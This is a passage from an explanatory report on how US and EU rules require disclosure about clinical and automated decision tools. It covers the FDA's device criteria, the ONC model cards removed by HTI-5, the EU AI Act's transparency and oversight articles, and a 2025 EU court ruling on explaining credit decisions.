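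Two other examples, neither involving an urgent decision, show how much a developer has to disclose. One tool suggests follow-up after a mammogram, and its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. It fails because the clinician can't tell which information it took from the patient's record, whether the developer kept the training and test data separate, or which variables mattered most. The other tool ranks depression treatments using published studies. It identifies its inputs but fails because it doesn't provide the full studies or indicate which ones best match the patient.

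A tool that fails the test counts as a medical device, so the company may need the FDA's clearance or approval before selling it, depending on the risk. All software that analyses X-rays is in this position, whether or not it explains its output. This resembles a compromise with London, because the regulator checks the product when clinicians can't check the reasoning. But official review isn't always the careful proof he wanted. Many devices reach the US market because they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and showing this may not require a clinical trial.

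The dosing tool only partly fits the guidance. Its inputs are ordinary medical information and the decision isn't urgent, but it recommends one specific dose. The FDA normally regards a specific treatment recommendation as a directive, which fails the third criterion. However, the agency says it won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Its examples include a tool that recommends a particular antibiotic, but none that sets the dose of a blood thinner.

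The fourth criterion concerns what the developer intends the software to let users do, so a tool can meet it even if nobody reads the reasoning. The FDA says some developers may need to test whether users can understand the basis of a recommendation. A test of new users before launch wouldn't reveal that doctors stop looking at the reasoning after six years. The guidance also sets no test for whether the stated reasons produced the recommendation, a gap that matters most for tools built on language models.

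### Model cards in US health records

A separate US rule required general documentation of predictive tools, such as sepsis alerts. It came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of the US health department that certifies software for electronic health records. Certification is voluntary, but nearly all general hospitals use certified software. From the start of 2025, developers who supplied a predictive tool with certified software had to give users 31 facts about the tool, which the rule called source attributes. Many people call the collection a model card.

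According to Nonalgorithmic, the rule required disclosure of who built the tool and who paid for it, which patients it was for, its known risks, the data it learned from, how well it performed in testing, and how the developer would maintain and monitor it. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes the rule as the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records.

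A model card is the same for every patient, so it can't show that one patient's kidney result is old, but it can expose faults that reasoning about one patient would hide. In a letter defending the requirement, the California Department of Justice (2026) cites a 2019 study of software that US hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. The software used the predicted cost of a patient's care as a measure of need. Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally sick white patients, and they received lower scores. A panel listing a patient's modest past costs would have made a low score look sensible. A model card stating that the tool predicted cost would have given a hospital reason to ask whether cost was the right thing to predict.

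In December 2025, ONC proposed to abolish the model cards, and in October 2026 it did so in the HTI-5 rule. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the rule also ends developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools and keep that work up to date. The US Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*, gives 28 December 2026 as the rule's main effective date.

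According to the California Department of Justice, ONC's proposal gave four reasons:

- Most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the information, and no public evidence showed that a single doctor, nurse or administrator had opened it.
- The expected savings and benefits had not appeared.
- Other technology companies sold similar AI tools without having to meet the requirement.
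- Removing the requirement would encourage innovation by reducing the burden on developers.

According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC added in the final rule that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for federal rules against discrimination. The government expects HTI-5 as a whole to save $1.55 billion. It removes 14 of the 60 certification criteria and revises seven others.

The claim that clinicians rarely opened the cards is believable, because people seldom open evidence that is one click away. But Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of commenters on the proposal opposed removing the cards, and that some said the real readers were hospitals' governance, purchasing and safety teams. Hospital committees can use the cards to decide whether to buy a tool, and later to check its performance against the supplier's promises. A committee that reads a card once might protect thousands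 of patients, so how often doctors open it at the bedside is a poor measure of its value.

California's evidence comes from an inquiry into hospital algorithms that began in 2022. Many hospitals said they relied on suppliers' assurances that the tools were unbiased, and had little insight into how the tools worked. The state also cites the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. About 90% of the more than 150 members who answered its survey rated AI transparency as important. Members of such a group are likely to favor transparency, and the survey doesn't show that anyone used the federal cards. The group also introduced its own model cards in 36 health systems, which shows that hospitals want the information but that some can get it without a federal rule.

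Small hospitals have less power to demand this information. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and ask for them again with every update. California notes that federal law still requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or disability as an input, and that losing the cards makes this harder.

HTI-5 doesn't remove every reason to disclose. A developer who wants to avoid device regulation still has to let clinicians review the basis of the software's recommendations, and the information the FDA suggests providing overlaps heavily with the model card. But the developer normally decides whether its own product qualifies, without the FDA checking first. The FDA's criteria also don't cover purely administrative software. California mentions an algorithm at the University of California, San Francisco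 that predicted which patients would miss appointments, so that clinics could double-book their slots. It double-booked poor and marginalised patients more often than others.

### The EU's rules for high-risk AI

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places duties on the companies that provide high-risk systems and on the organisations that use them, which it calls deployers. High-risk systems fall into two groups. The first consists of products such as medical devices that already need certification by an outside body. The second, listed in Annex III, covers uses such as credit scoring, recruitment, policing, courts and the triage of emergency patients. The dosing tool would probably belong to the first group, and a tool like COMPAS to the second.

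Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly. The system must come with instructions that cover its purpose, accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks and, where applicable, any features that help explain its output. The article is mainly meant for deployers, such as hospitals, rather than patients, and a provider could comply without showing the reasoning behind every recommendation.

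Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system. Reminders failed in the vehicle task, so this awareness may not help much. The Act doesn't set a minimum share of wrong recommendations that overseers should catch.

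Two further duties create the record that investigators need. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. A patient may sue two years later, so a hospital would be wise to keep its logs longer.

Under Article 86, people can ask a deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers nearly all of Annex III but not the medical devices in the other group. A patient whom triage software placed at the back of the queue could therefore request an explanation under Article 86, but the patient who received the overdose could not.

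Articles 13 and 14 of the Act were originally due to apply to the systems in Annex III from 2 August 2026, and to products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. On that timetable, neither article applies yet. The postponement doesn't directly cover Article 86, but that article depends on the definition of a high-risk system, which the postponement does cover, so it will probably have little effect before December 2027.

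### A refused phone contract

Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives someone subject to an automated decision the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice explained what this means in case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025.

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, whom the court calls CK, a €10-a-month contract. An automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that CK wasn't creditworthy enough. CK asked how the agency had reached this result, but the agency resisted giving details, citing trade secrets.

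The court ruled that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles that it actually applied to CK's data to reach that result. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much different personal data would have changed the result. Glenn Rodríguez lacked this kind of explanation, which is called a counterfactual explanation.

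The word "actually" matters for modern systems because a plausible but made-up rationale wouldn't describe the procedure the agency applied. The ruling therefore seems to require some degree of faithfulness, though the court didn't say how to test for it.

A company that thinks an explanation would reveal its trade secrets must still give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against those of the person who asked for the explanation and decides how much to disclose. US defendants scored by COMPAS have no comparable general right to an explanation.

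### What the patient could find out

| Rule | Who gets access | To what | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's fourth criterion | Health professionals who use software outside device regulation | The tool's inputs, method and testing, and the basis of each recommendation | At the time of the decision, on screen or in the labelling |
| US source attributes | Users of certified health record software | 31 facts about a predictive tool | At any time until HTI-5 takes effect on 28 December 2026 |
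| AI Act, Article 13 | Deployers | Instructions, accuracy, limitations and help with interpreting the output | Before and during use, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | People who oversee the system | The means to understand, override and stop it | During use, from the same dates |
| AI Act, Article 86 | People who believe a decision harmed them | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | After the decision, on request |
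| Data protection law, as interpreted in C-203/22 | People subject to automated decisions | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data | On request, normally within a month, already in force |

None of these rules requires a tool to display its full reasoning with every recommendation, and they give little to the patient in the hospital example. In the US, the FDA's criteria and the model cards serve professionals. Privacy law lets patients see the records that a hospital used to make decisions about them, which should include the old kidney result. Whether the patient can also see how the tool used that result may depend on whether the hospital saved the calculation.

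In the EU, the patient can obtain the personal data that the hospital processed, including the test and its date. The right to an explanation of the logic is less certain, because it applies to decisions that a machine makes alone, and a doctor signed this prescription. In December 2023, the Court of Justice held in a case about credit scores that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A patient's lawyer could argue that a doctor who hasn't read the panel for years draws just as strongly on the tool. It isn't clear whether a court would extend the credit ruling to medical advice, but if it did, the patient would have a stronger right to an explanation because the doctor hadn't checked.
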